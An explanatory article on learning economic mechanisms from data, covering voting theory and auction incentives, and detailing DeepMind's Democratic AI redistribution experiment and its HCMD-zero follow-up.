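# Learning value-aligned mechanisms from data

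## What a mechanism is and how one can be learned

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what people do or report into an outcome for a group. In an auction, for example, people submit bids, and the rules determine who gets the item and what that person pays. Elections, tax schedules, systems for matching donated kidneys to patients and formulas for sharing a common fund are also mechanisms. Designers have usually written the rules themselves and, where they could, proved theorems about them. In a learned mechanism, an algorithm fits the details of the rules to data, such as records of how people played a game, how they voted, or which of two patients they thought should come first. Researchers hope that rules fitted this way will produce outcomes that match the values of the people affected.

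According to the Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), the general definition of a mechanism comes from the economist Leonid Hurwicz. In 1960 he described it as a game in which participants send messages to each other or to a central office, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. The messages can be bids, ballots, tax returns or coins dropped into a pot. Stakeholders are everyone the outcome affects, often a larger group than the participants. For example, a child whose parents vote on a school budget is a stakeholder but can't vote.

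### Why private preferences make design hard

People's preferences are private, so a designer cannot simply compute the best outcome and impose it. The designer has to rely on what people report, and people who understand how a rule will use their reports often have a reason to distort them.

The Nobel account illustrates this with a piano that Erika owns and Peter might buy. Each names a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Erika benefits from naming slightly more than the piano is worth to her, because she gets a better price whenever it sells and loses only the sales that were barely worth making. Peter has the same reason to name slightly less than it is worth to him. If each person's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then in the best equilibrium the piano is sold only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least 1/4. This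 loses about 16% of the average gain possible from trade. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism with voluntary participation can capture all of the gain.

Changing an auction's rules can sometimes remove the reason to shade, or bid less than the item is worth to the bidder. Suppose Ana values an item at 10 and Ben values it at 7. In a first-price auction, each submits one sealed bid, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Ana would gain nothing by winning with a bid of 10, so she bids less, though each reduction lowers both the price and her chance of winning. Her best bid depends on what she expects Ben to bid. Suppose each knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. If Ben bids half his value, a bid of *b* from Ana wins with probability *b*/10. Her expected gain is (10 − *b*) × *b*/10, which is highest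 when *b* is 5. By the same reasoning, Ben bids 3.50, so Ana wins and pays 5.

In a second-price auction with two bidders, the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. Suppose an item is worth 10 to Ana and 7 to Ben, and each bids that amount. Ana wins, pays 7 and gains 3. Any other bid above 7 would have given her the same result, and with a bid below 7 she would have lost the item. Ben could win only by bidding more than 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to him. William Vickrey showed in 1961 that bidding one's true value is the best strategy in this auction whatever the others do, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020). Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible when no one gains by misreporting what they want.

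In principle, restricting the search to incentive-compatible mechanisms doesn't rule out any outcome that other mechanisms could achieve. *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) explains why with an imaginary interface between each person and the mechanism. The person tells the interface what they want, and the interface submits whatever report would serve them best. In Ana's first-price auction, the interface would halve every number. If she types 10, it bids 5, and she has no reason to type anything else. The outcome is the same as before, and everyone has told the truth. Economists call this argument the revelation principle. It works only if the interface uses the right strategy, though, and halving is right only if values are spread evenly from 0 to 20.

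### The learning problem in one formula

To learn a mechanism is to search a family of rules for the one with the best expected result:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,g(x,\ f_{\theta}(a))\,\big],\qquad x\sim P,\quad a\sim B(x,f_{\theta})$$

The rule *f* has adjustable parameters θ. A group of people *x*, with their preferences and resources, comes from a population *P*. Their actions or reports under the rule are *a*, which the model *B* predicts. The objective *g* scores the outcome for those people, and 𝔼 averages over groups and their responses. Changing θ changes the outcome of a given set of actions, and it also changes the actions, because people respond to the rule.

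Ana and Ben's auction shows what happens to an algorithm that forgets the people's response. Let the winner pay θ times her own bid plus (1 − θ) times the other bid, so that θ = 1 is the first-price auction and θ = 0 the second-price one, and let the objective be the seller's revenue. An algorithm that assumes everyone always bids their true value will compute an average revenue of 6.67 at θ = 0 and 13.33 at θ = 1, and will choose θ = 1. But bidders who understand the rule bid only 1/(1 + θ) of their value, and the average revenue comes to 6.67 at every θ. The improvement does not exist. (This is a case of the revenue-equivalence theorem, which Vickrey found and Myerson generalised in 1981.)

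Applying the formula to a real case requires specifying the family of rules, the model of behaviour, the objective and the population.

The family has to be much smaller than the set of all possible rules. When three people vote on two options, there are eight combinations of votes, and if ties are allowed, each combination can lead to three results. That makes 3⁸, or 6,561, possible rules. With ten voters, the number of rules has 489 digits. A designer may narrow the field to tax schedules with a fixed set of brackets, or to the functions a particular neural network can compute. A narrow family yields rules that people can read, but it may leave out the good ones. A neural network leaves out much less, but in *Deep mechanism design*, a review of the field, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out that such networks are hard to interpret and that social policies owe part of their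 legitimacy to being understood.

An algorithm may need to try thousands of rules, and experiments with people are too slow and expensive for that, so researchers usually train against a participant model, a program that predicts how people will act or vote. One way to build it is imitation learning, in which researchers record what people did in many situations and fit a program to predict the action from the situation. The program reproduces habits and mistakes that economic theory would not predict. Another way is reinforcement learning, which needs no examples of human behaviour. A program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that brought more reward become more frequent. For example, a simulated taxpayer rewarded with its income minus the effort of earning it can learn a response to a tax that no real person has ever paid. The same technique can train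 the mechanism itself, with the choice of an outcome as the action and *g* as the reward.

Both kinds of participant model are weakest at predicting how people will respond to a new mechanism, which is where they are needed most. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that predictions can be quite poor outside the conditions that produced the training data, and a new mechanism is a new condition. Imitation also misses tipping points, such as when enough people own telephones that everyone else wants one too. Reinforcement learning can find such responses if the reward describes what real people care about, but often nobody knows whether it does.

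The choice of population determines whose behaviour the rule fits and whose benefit enters the average. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats collective decisions as guesses about a population from a sample of its opinions. For yes-or-no issues, the number of opinions enough to guarantee a given accuracy grows with the complexity of the set of decisions the rule may choose from, so a flexible family of rules needs more data than a simple one. The number also grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes roughly four times as many opinions. The guarantee covers only the population sampled, so a million opinions from paid online workers in one country guarantee nothing about the opinions of everyone else.

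### Where the objective comes from

The objective is where values enter most directly, and it has three main sources.

A designer can write a formula that scores outcomes. One well-known tax simulation used total income multiplied by a measure of equality. A formula is open to inspection and quick to compute, which matters when training takes millions of steps. But it expresses the designer's view of a good outcome, which the people who live under the rule may not share.

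Researchers can instead ask people to vote between two mechanisms they have experienced, or to judge which of two recipients has the stronger claim. This brings in views other than the designer's. But as Tacchetti and colleagues note, what people say they prefer does not always match what they do. People also disagree, so somebody still has to choose an aggregation rule, which combines many preferences into one ranking or choice.

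An analyst can also infer an institution's values from its past decisions, by looking for the weights on different people's interests under which those decisions would have been the best available. This requires no questionnaire, and the record shows the trade-offs officials made when something was at stake. But because the method attributes everything in the record to the institution's values, an old prejudice, a clerical error or a budget limit the analyst did not know about will also look like something the institution wanted.

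### Combining votes and judgements

When there are two options, majority vote picks the one that more people prefer, and the case for this rule is unusually strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that no other rule accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always responds in the right direction when voters change their minds.

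This no longer holds with three options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with an example in which three people rank options A, B and C. The first person ranks A first, then B, then C. The second ranks B first, then C, then A, and the third ranks C first, then A, then B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever option the group picks, a majority prefers another.

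The Borda count, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda, avoids such cycles by adding up points. With four options, each ballot gives four points to the voter's top choice, three to the next, then two, then one. Suppose fifteen people vote on the options w, x, y and z. Eight rank them z, x, y, w. Six rank them x, z, w, y. One person, whom we can call Carla, ranks them y, x, z, w. Option z wins by a single point. Carla would rather have x than z, and she can get it by submitting a false ballot, x, y, w, z:

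| Option | Points if Carla is honest | Points if Carla misreports |
|---|---|---|
| x | 51 | 52 |
| y | 26 | 25 |
| z | 52 | 51 |
| w | 21 | 22 |

Nobody, including Carla, changed their preference between x and z, and eight of the fifteen still prefer z. The winner changed because Carla moved the other two options in her ranking.

Often researchers have no full rankings, only a large pile of choices between pairs. The usual tool for these is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option *y* a score *r*(*y*) and assumes that the chance of someone preferring *y* to *z* depends on the difference between their scores:

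$$\Pr(y \text{ preferred to } z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}$$

If the scores are equal, each option is equally likely to win. With a lead of one point, *y* wins 73% of the time, and with a lead of two points, 88%. An algorithm fits the model by searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The model has a single scale for everyone, so it treats a disagreement between two people as noise around a shared opinion.

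When people hold different values, fitting the model amounts to holding an election. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that, with unlimited data and a freely adjustable score for every option, the fitted scores put the options in the same order as the Borda count. A team can therefore adopt this voting rule without ever having discussed it. The proof relies on the fact that, at the best fit, each option's average predicted win rate against the alternatives equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ordering by score is the same as ordering by win rate. An option's Borda total is its win rate on another scale, provided that the comparisons draw evenly on all the options. Like the Borda count, the fitted model tends to favour options that most people find acceptable over options that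 a narrow majority loves and the rest dislike.

### Two limits on every rule

Carla's ballot and the three-way cycle illustrate general results. By Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951, a rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking cannot do all of the following: accept every combination of rankings, always return a consistent ranking, follow unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, and avoid making one person a dictator. Majority voting can return an inconsistent ranking, as the three-way cycle shows. The Borda count violates the condition on pairs, since Carla reversed the group's order of x and z although nobody's view of those two had changed.

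The theorem of Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) concerns rules that select a single winner. If the rule accepts every combination of rankings and at least three options can win, then either one voter dictates the result or a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

These theorems also apply to learned rules, because they cover every function from rankings to results, and a trained neural network is such a function whatever data it was trained on. Qiu proves results similar to Arrow's for rules that work from only a sample of opinions, so sampling does not avoid the problem either.

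Knowing something about people's preferences in advance can help. Conitzer and Sandholm saw this as an advantage of designing a mechanism for one setting at a time, because a rule may do well in that setting even if it would fail on preferences nobody there holds. If voters are choosing a tax rate, and each has a favourite rate and likes others less the further they are from it, then majority voting produces no cycles and gives no one a reason to lie. The second-price auction is truthful for a similar reason: its designer could assume that every bidder cares only about getting the item and paying less for it. Human designers have relied on such assumptions for decades, so this advantage is not specific to learning, and it disappears when people with other preferences take part. Another way around Arrow's theorem is to measure how much each person gains on a scale that allows comparison between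 people. Welfare functions, formulas that turn everyone's benefit into one score for the group, use such a scale, and whoever uses one has to defend the scale.

### From automated design to human preferences

Conitzer and Sandholm's 2002 paper introduced the idea of having a computer design the mechanism, and founded the field of automated mechanism design. Their algorithm was to take the number of participants, the preferences each might have and the probability of each preference, and return the best mechanism that nobody could manipulate. They proved that if the mechanism cannot choose outcomes at random, the problem is NP-complete even for two participants, so nobody knows a fast method for all cases. If the mechanism may use lotteries, linear programming, a standard technique, solves the problem, but the calculation still grows exponentially as the description of people's valuations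 gets finer.

Starting in 2017, Paul Dütting and colleagues replaced the exhaustive description with two neural networks, one to decide who gets which items and one to set the payments. They trained the networks on sampled valuations to raise revenue while limiting how much a bidder could gain by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reports that these networks rediscovered the best auctions where those were known and outperformed strong alternatives where the best auction is unknown. The objective was still the seller's revenue, and the bidders were simulated.

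Human preferences became part of the objective when developers of language models began fitting scores to people's choices between answers, and when other researchers built objectives from surveys and votes in economic games. The experiments on redistribution defined the objective most literally, scoring the algorithm by the number of players who would vote for its rule. Much of this work is still at an early stage. In 2025, Tacchetti and colleagues described the research on social and economic policy as largely at the proof-of-concept stage, and An and Du list 18 open problems, including how to prove that a trained mechanism is safe from manipulation.

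## A redistribution rule trained to win votes

People who invest money together have to decide how to share the proceeds. An equal split ignores who put in more, while a split in proportion to contributions favours whoever had more to put in. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, trained a neural network to divide the proceeds of an investment game in the way that would attract the most votes against a rival division. They then let new players, with money at stake, choose between the network's rule and several others. They called their method Democratic AI. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022) objects to AI researchers using the word "democratic" for work on voting and social choice without engaging with political philosophy.

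### The investment game

Four players play ten rounds. In every round, one of them receives 10 coins, and the other three receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each, depending on the group. These endowments stay the same throughout. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a mechanism then divides all of it among the four players, so whatever it withholds from one player goes to the others.

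If the mechanism splits the fund equally, the game is the public goods game that economists have long used to study cooperation. A coin in the fund becomes 1.6 coins, of which each player receives 0.4. The group gains 0.6 of a coin, but the player who gave the coin loses 0.6. Suppose all four players start with 10 coins. If everyone gives everything, each earns 16, and if nobody gives anything, each earns 10. A player who gives nothing while the other three give everything earns 22.

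The researchers recruited people online in the UK and the US. Participants played live in groups of four and could earn up to £8 in 20 to 30 minutes. Each group played ten practice rounds under an equal split, then ten rounds under a mechanism labelled referee A and ten under referee B. Nobody explained either mechanism, so players had to infer what each one rewarded from their payouts. They then voted for the referee they wanted for four more paid rounds.

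### Three baselines and one round

The baselines correspond to three positions in political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule pays everyone the same amount. The libertarian rule pays each player 1.6 times what that player contributed, so nobody's choice affects anyone else. The liberal egalitarian rule looks at the fraction of their endowment that each player gave. The idea is that people should answer for their choices but not for how much they happened to start with. If player *i* has endowment *e* and contributes *c*, the payout *y* is

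$$y_i = 1.6\,C\cdot\frac{\rho_i}{P},\qquad \rho_i=\frac{c_i}{e_i}$$

where *C* is the sum of all contributions and *P* is the sum of the four fractions ρ.

In an example round, the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins. The richer player gives 5 coins and the others give all 4 of theirs. The contributions total 17 coins, and the fund grows to 27.2.

| Baseline | Payout to the richer player | Payout to each other player | Richer player's earnings, with the 5 coins kept |
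|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

In the last row, the richer player has given half and the others everything, so the fractions are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. They add up to 3.5, and the richer player receives 0.5/3.5, or one seventh, of the fund.

If the richer player gives all 10 coins under the liberal egalitarian rule, the fund grows to 35.2. Everyone has then given everything, so each player receives a quarter of it, or 8.8. The richer player would have done better to keep all 10 coins, and giving only some of them is also worse than giving none. But if the richer player gives nothing, the fund shrinks to 19.2 and the others get 6.4 each instead of 8.8. So the rule that treats the poorer players best in this round depends on coins that the richer player has good reason to withhold.

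The problem gets worse as the others get poorer. If everyone gives everything, the richer player gets back 6.4 coins when the others have 2 each, breaks even when they have 5 each, and makes a profit when they have 6 each, getting back 11.2. When all four have the same endowment, the problem disappears and the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules become identical.

People behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. In a first experiment with 756 players, contributions fell over the ten rounds under the equal split and rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, players with 2 or 4 coins quickly learned to give more, while the richer player's contributions stayed flat. Richer players gave less under this rule when the others had less. A popular mechanism would have to benefit the poorer majority without discouraging the richest player from contributing.

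### Training on simulated players

To search for such a mechanism, Koster and colleagues built models of the participants by imitation learning. They trained a recurrent neural network, which can carry information forward from earlier rounds, on records of about 4,000 people playing pilot versions of the game under various mechanisms and endowments. After each round, the network receives every player's endowment, contribution, fraction of endowment given and payout. It then estimates how likely one particular player is to give each number of coins, from 0 to 10, in the next round. The researchers chose the network's settings by testing it on the games of another 384 people.

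Four copies of this network can play a complete game, with the contributions drawn at random from the predicted probabilities. The simulated players also need to vote. In the pilot sessions, the best predictor of a person's vote was their payout relative to their endowment, so the researchers used this formula:

$$\Pr(\text{vote for A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4\,(R_A-R_B)}}$$

*R* is the sum of a player's payouts under a mechanism, each divided by the player's endowment. The curve has the same shape as the Bradley-Terry model, with payouts in place of fitted scores. If a player with an endowment of 4 coins receives 4 more coins in total under A, the difference in *R* is 1, and the player votes for A with a probability of 80%. For a player with an endowment of 10 coins, the same probability requires a difference of 10 coins. A mechanism therefore gains more votes by giving a coin to a poorer player.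 The researchers tried a wide range of values in place of 1.4 and got similar mechanisms.

An election also needs an opponent. To find a strong one, the researchers defined a family of rules with two adjustable numbers, *v* and *w*, each between 0 and 1:

$$y_i = v\,y_i^{\text{rel}}+(1-v)\,y_i^{\text{abs}}$$

$$y_i^{\text{abs}}=1.6\,[\,w\,c_i+(1-w)\,c_{-i}\,],\qquad y_i^{\text{rel}}=1.6\,\frac{C}{P}\,[\,w\,\rho_i+(1-w)\,\rho_{-i}\,]$$

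The subscript −*i* marks the average over the other three players. The number *w* sets how much a payout depends on the player's own contribution, and *v* sets whether the rule counts coins or fractions of endowments. The libertarian rule has *w* = 1 and *v* = 0, and the liberal egalitarian rule has *w* = 1 and *v* = 1. The strict egalitarian rule has *w* = 1/4, which gives everyone the same amount whatever *v* is. In simulated elections between rules from across this family, the liberal egalitarian rule won the most votes, and the researchers made it the opponent in training.

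The mechanism is a second neural network. In each round, it receives each of the four players' endowment, contribution and the fraction of the endowment contributed. It returns each player's share of the fund, with all shares positive and adding up to 1. It has no memory, so a payout in round 8 cannot depend on what a player did in round 3. The researchers designed it so that if two players swap seats, their payouts swap too, which prevents it from favouring a player because of their seat.

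Training consisted of 10,000 updates. For each update, the program simulated 512 games under the current version of the network and 512 under the liberal egalitarian rule, paired the games and collected 2,048 simulated votes. It then adjusted the network's parameters to win more votes.

Finding that direction takes some care. A small change in the parameters changes the payouts, and the payouts enter the voting formula, so ordinary calculus gives that part of the effect. But payouts also influence what the simulated players contribute in later rounds. Players give whole coins, and a jump from 4 coins to 5 has no slope to calculate. The probabilities of giving 4 or 5 coins do change smoothly, however, and a technique called the policy gradient makes use of this:

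$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[J]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta J+(J-\bar J)\sum_{i}\sum_{t=2}^{10}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(c_i^{t})\Big]$$

*J* is the expected number of votes from a game, *J̄* is its average over the batch, and *p* is the probability that the participant model gave to player *i*'s contribution in round *t*. The first term is the direct effect of payouts on votes. The second makes contributions more likely if they occurred in games with more votes than average, and less likely if they occurred in games with fewer. The sum starts at round 2 because players choose their first contribution before the mechanism has paid anyone. The second term lets the network learn that underpaying the richer player loses votes later, when the fund runs out.

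The trained mechanism could produce payouts that no pilot player had received, so the researchers let real people play under it, added the new records to the data, and trained both networks again. They named the final version the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism.

### Elections with real players

After playing under both mechanisms, each group voted, and a lottery weighted by the votes picked the mechanism for the last four rounds. If three players voted for A and one for B, A had a 75% chance. Each vote was worth 25 percentage points. If a player expects to earn 2 coins a round more under A than under B, voting for A rather than B raises her expected earnings by half a coin a round, however the other three vote. She therefore never has a reason to vote for the mechanism she likes less.

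An ordinary majority vote between two options would not reward dishonesty either, since the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies only when at least three options can win. But a group of four would often tie, and her vote would matter only if the others were closely divided, whereas every vote counts under the lottery.

The learned rule won more than half of the votes against each of the three baselines. The table also gives its results against a rule trained in the same way on simulated rational players and against human referees.

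| Rival | Players voting | Share who chose the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 55% |
| Rule trained on rational players | 736 | 57% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62% |

These are shares of individual votes, not of groups in which the learned rule won a majority. Four people who have just played together have seen the same events, so their votes are not independent. The researchers allowed for this when they tested the learned rule against the baselines and the rational-player rule, and in each case a result this strong would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

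The learned rule beat the strict egalitarian and libertarian rules at every level of inequality, with between 56% and 67% of the votes. Its results against the liberal egalitarian rule depended heavily on the endowments. It won 64.5% of the votes when all players had 10 coins, 54.5% when the poorer players had 6 or 8, and 47.4% when they had 2 or 4. A table in the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), reports the 2-coin and 4-coin results separately. The learned rule narrowly won when the poorer players had 4 coins, with 172 of 332 votes, but lost when they had 2, with 162 of 372 (43.5%).

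The learned rule lost in the most unequal groups in the experiment. Their endowments have a Gini coefficient of 0.38, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and values near 1 mean one person has nearly everything. Koster and colleagues compare this to present-day Russia. They tested the two most unequal conditions together and found no reliable difference between the rules, though their test could only have detected a win for the learned rule. The preprint mentions simulations in which the liberal egalitarian rule was the best available when the poorer players had 2 coins. Such players can give only 0, 1 or 2 coins, so a more elaborate rule has few differences in behaviour to respond to.

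The learned rule also won when endowments were equal. There were no rich or poor players to redistribute between, so it must have attracted votes in some other way. In this case the liberal egalitarian rule returns 1.6 times what each player gave. Tacchetti and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the original study, report that the learned rule overcompensated players who gave more. They suggest that this helped people discover sooner that giving everything is profitable.

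The published counts are not fully consistent. The votes in the learned rule's comparisons with the three baselines add up to 3,260, but the article gives 2,508 participants for the same experiment. For the comparison with the liberal egalitarian rule, the preprint's table has 1,768 votes and the article has 1,744. Using the preprint's count would lower the learned rule's share from 54.5% to 53.8%. Neither discrepancy changes which rule won overall.

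The practice rounds may also have distorted the results by making an equal split look normal. The researchers ran extra groups that also practised under the libertarian rule, and in the conditions they checked, players still preferred the learned rule.

### What the learned rule rewards

Because the mechanism has no memory, the researchers could draw it as a map. The axes show the fraction of their endowment that the richer player gave and the average fraction that the poorer players gave, and the colour shows the richer player's share of the fund. The rule mostly pays people in proportion to the fraction they gave, as the liberal egalitarian rule does. The main difference is that it returns almost nothing to players who give less than about half of their endowment. In a summary for DeepMind's website, Koster and colleagues add that it especially rewarded players whose relative contributions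 were generous.

A made-up rule shows how this kind of steepness increases both the reward for giving a larger fraction than the others and the penalty for giving a smaller one. Each player's share of the fund is proportional to the square of the fraction they gave, so giving half counts for only a quarter as much as giving everything. The endowments are again 10, 4, 4 and 4. If the poorer players give 2 coins each and the richer player gives all 10, the richer player receives 10.2 coins under the liberal egalitarian rule and 14.6 under the squared one. If the poorer players give everything and the richer player gives 5, the richer player receives 3.9 coins under the liberal egalitarian rule and 2.1 under the squared one.

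Under the squared rule, the richer player still loses coins when everyone gives everything, receiving a quarter of the fund, or 8.8 coins, after contributing 10. The learned rule can give that player a different share, because the network's inputs include endowments. "In proportion to the fraction given" is only an approximate description of how the learned rule behaves.

The learned rule also struck a good balance between total earnings and equality. The libertarian rule encourages people to contribute but leaves the initial gap in place, while an equal split narrows the gap but contributions fall. Koster and colleagues describe the learned rule as a hybrid that combines progressive redistribution with sanctions on free riders, people who benefit from the fund without contributing much to it. Neither idea is new, and the family of rules the researchers wrote down already included the liberal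 egalitarian half, but no rule in that family has a threshold like the one the network found.

In a short questionnaire after voting, players rated the learned rule as more transparent and predictable than the strict egalitarian one. This is strange, since an equal split is about the simplest rule there is. Perhaps they were judging how well they could predict their own payout, which under an equal split depends mostly on what the three other players do.

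The network had no memory, which made its rule easier to describe and kept it from building up a record of any one player. The researchers see the method as a way to find candidate policies, with elected representatives still deciding which to adopt. They acknowledge that an objective based on majority votes can favour a majority at a minority's expense.

### Human referees

To see whether people could do as well as the network, the researchers recruited 61 former players as referees and trained them for up to an hour. Each referee practised on three games with simulated players, compared with about five million games for the network, and learned after each game how many votes they had won. Each then divided the fund for a group of new players with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, and earned £2 for every vote. The same players played under the learned rule, and 62.4% of them preferred it.

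Human referees take time to decide, so players might have voted for the network simply because it was faster. To prevent this, the researchers delayed its decisions by times drawn from a human pilot, according to the preprint. The network ended up slightly slower than the human referees, taking 40 seconds a round to their 33. Players did not know which referee was human, and Koster and colleagues note that some might have preferred a person had they known.

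The human referees' payouts depended less on what players had contributed than the network's did. The referees were reluctant to give the richer player very little, and they gave too little to players who had contributed generously from small endowments. They did this even though they could remember earlier rounds and the network had no memory of them.

Beating the human referees is a weaker result than beating human design in general, because the referees were amateurs who improvised each division. In groups with the same endowments, the liberal egalitarian formula, a fixed rule taken from philosophy, won about 48% of the votes against the learned rule, compared with the referees' 38%.

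### Whether training needs human data

Koster and colleagues tested whether records of human games were necessary for training. They trained a second mechanism in the same way, but replaced the imitation networks with rational players, which are simulated players that pursue only their own interests. Each rational player starts with a random level of generosity. After every round, it shifts its contribution in whichever direction would raise its own earnings if the other players' contributions stayed the same.

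Of 736 people who played under both mechanisms, 57.2% preferred the one trained on human data. Under unequal endowments, the rational-player mechanism paid out mainly to the three poorer players and returned little to the richer one. Real players with 10 coins soon stopped contributing, which left everyone less to share, even though favouring the poorer players might seem a good way to win three votes out of four. In the preprint, the mechanism trained on human data did best under moderate inequality, with about 65% of the votes when the poorer players had 6 or 8 coins. It won only 51% when they had 4 and 55% when they had 2. With equal endowments, the two mechanisms were nearly tied.

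The researchers conclude that human data may be crucial, but the experiment supports this only for data on how people contribute. Both mechanisms trained on votes from the same formula, which came from human pilot data, and only the model of contributions differed. The rational simulated players also knew the mechanism exactly at every point in training, while the people whose behaviour the imitation networks copied had to discover each mechanism by playing. Some of the difference in results may be due to that knowledge rather than to self-interest.

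Several of the same researchers succeeded with a similar experiment that used no human data. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) trained a mechanism for almost the same game on simulated players who adjust their contributions to earn more. The objective was to maximize the players' total earnings, not votes. Training used two nested loops. In the inner loop, four simulated players adapted to a fixed mechanism over ten steps. The outer loop changed the mechanism to raise earnings summed over all ten steps, which rewarded it for getting players to cooperate early.

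Balaguer and colleagues then tested the mechanism on 236 groups of people with endowments in the ratio 10 to 5 to 4 to 3. Average earnings were higher than under an equal split, a random split, or payouts in proportion to either the coins players gave or the fraction of their endowment they gave. The researchers had to discard 39% of the responses because so many players dropped out. Payouts in proportion to coins already give self-interested players a reason to contribute everything, which maximizes total earnings, so a trained mechanism can improve on them only by getting people to contribute everything sooner.

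The two results are compatible because nobody voted in that study and it included no rival mechanism trained on human data. Self-interested simulated players may be good enough for learning how to raise earnings, but winning votes under unequal endowments seems to require better predictions of when real people will stop contributing to the fund.

Language models are a newer substitute for human players, since they can play without training on records of the game. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), simulated players gave about 60% of their endowment when they could see each other's contributions and about 35% when they could not. People also give more when contributions are visible. The simulated players also reacted as people do to whether the game was called "Teamwork" or "Taxation", though perhaps too strongly.

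*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026) reported less encouraging results from a broader test. People usually give less as a public goods game goes on, but only one of the eleven language models tested did so. Seven gave more at the end than at the start, and three gave the same amount at both points. A simple model from 2001, in which players give more when others do, reproduced the human decline, with contributions falling from 48% of the endowment to 7%. Letting players punish each other raises contributions among people, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine language models for which the comparison was possible.

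Errors of this kind would matter a great deal in the investment game. The learned rule's most distinctive feature is that it withholds money from free riders, and a mechanism would be unlikely to learn this from players who rarely free ride or who respond to punishment by giving less. Networks fitted to records of human behaviour have done better. They worked in the redistribution study, and in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025) they predicted how people would respond to new ways of allocating a shared resource.

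## Learning a rule from nothing but repeated elections

A program that imitates people can learn only from what they did under rules someone has already tried. Tacchetti and colleagues describe this as a general paradox, because researchers need a good model of people to train a good mechanism, but they can't fit that model until people have lived under the mechanism. Koster and colleagues dealt with it by collecting more games partway through training. They also chose an opponent for their network from a family of rules they had written themselves.

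Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) made repeated data collection the core of the method in *HCMD-zero* (HCMD stands for human-centred mechanism design). All seven researchers had worked on the earlier study, and they reused its investment game. The rule starts out random and no longer trains against an opponent.

### Seven rounds of play, prediction and improvement

Each round began with groups of four human players playing the ten-round game twice under the current rule, with the same endowments both times. Each player then voted for the game they preferred. The players believed their votes could decide which mechanism they would face next. In training the votes could not affect this, because both candidates were the same rule, but nobody had told the players how either mechanism worked.

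The researchers then fitted two participant models to all the games collected so far. One, a recurrent network much like the one in the earlier study, predicted contributions. The other predicted votes. Its inputs were the four players' endowments, contributions and payouts in each of ten rounds, 120 numbers in all. The model scored each game as a weighted sum of these numbers, and the difference between two games' scores determined the probability of a vote for either, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The voting formula in the earlier study had counted only a player's own payouts. Because the new model's weights were fitted to the votes, it could also capture preferences about what other players gave or received.

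Next, the program improved the rule by running it against a copy of itself in simulated elections. Each update used 1,000 simulated games, spread evenly over the five sets of endowments. There were 2,000 updates in most rounds and 10,000 in the last. More updates per round would have taken the rule further from the conditions in which the participant models were trained, making their predictions less reliable, while fewer would have required more rounds and paying new players for each one.

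To decide when to stop, the researchers ran simulated elections between every pair of versions of the rule, with the newest participant models as players and voters. After seven rounds, further training no longer produced a meaningful lead over earlier versions. The voters were simulated, so the loop could also have stopped because the voting model was too crude to detect a better rule.

The seven rounds involved 1,656 people in 414 groups, with 42 to 101 groups in each round. The study cost about $40,000. It used 1,242 games played by people for training, about a quarter of the 4,809 in the earlier study, although the earlier count includes some games that players dropped out of.

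### How a rule can learn from a contest with itself

Two games under the same rule still differ, because people do not play the same way twice. Suppose the rule is an equal split and the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4. In one game, everyone gives everything, the fund grows to 35.2 coins and each player receives 8.8 coins a round. In the other, the richer player gives nothing and the others give everything, so the fund grows to 19.2 coins and each player receives 4.8. If a poorer player votes for the first game, her vote shows what kind of game she likes, although it can't show which rule is better, since both games used the same one. The program can then look for a rule that produces more games of that kind.

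The rule in force limits what can be learned from the votes. Under an equal split, everyone receives the same payout in a given round, so it is hard to tell whether people are voting for a large payout for themselves or for a large fund. A rule with unequal payouts separates these two motives, which is another reason to go back to real players after each change.

Players start the second game having already played ten rounds under the same rule, which complicates the comparison. The voting model scores both games with the same weights, so it cannot represent a preference based only on which game came last. If people had such a preference, the model would attribute it to some other feature of second games, such as higher contributions.

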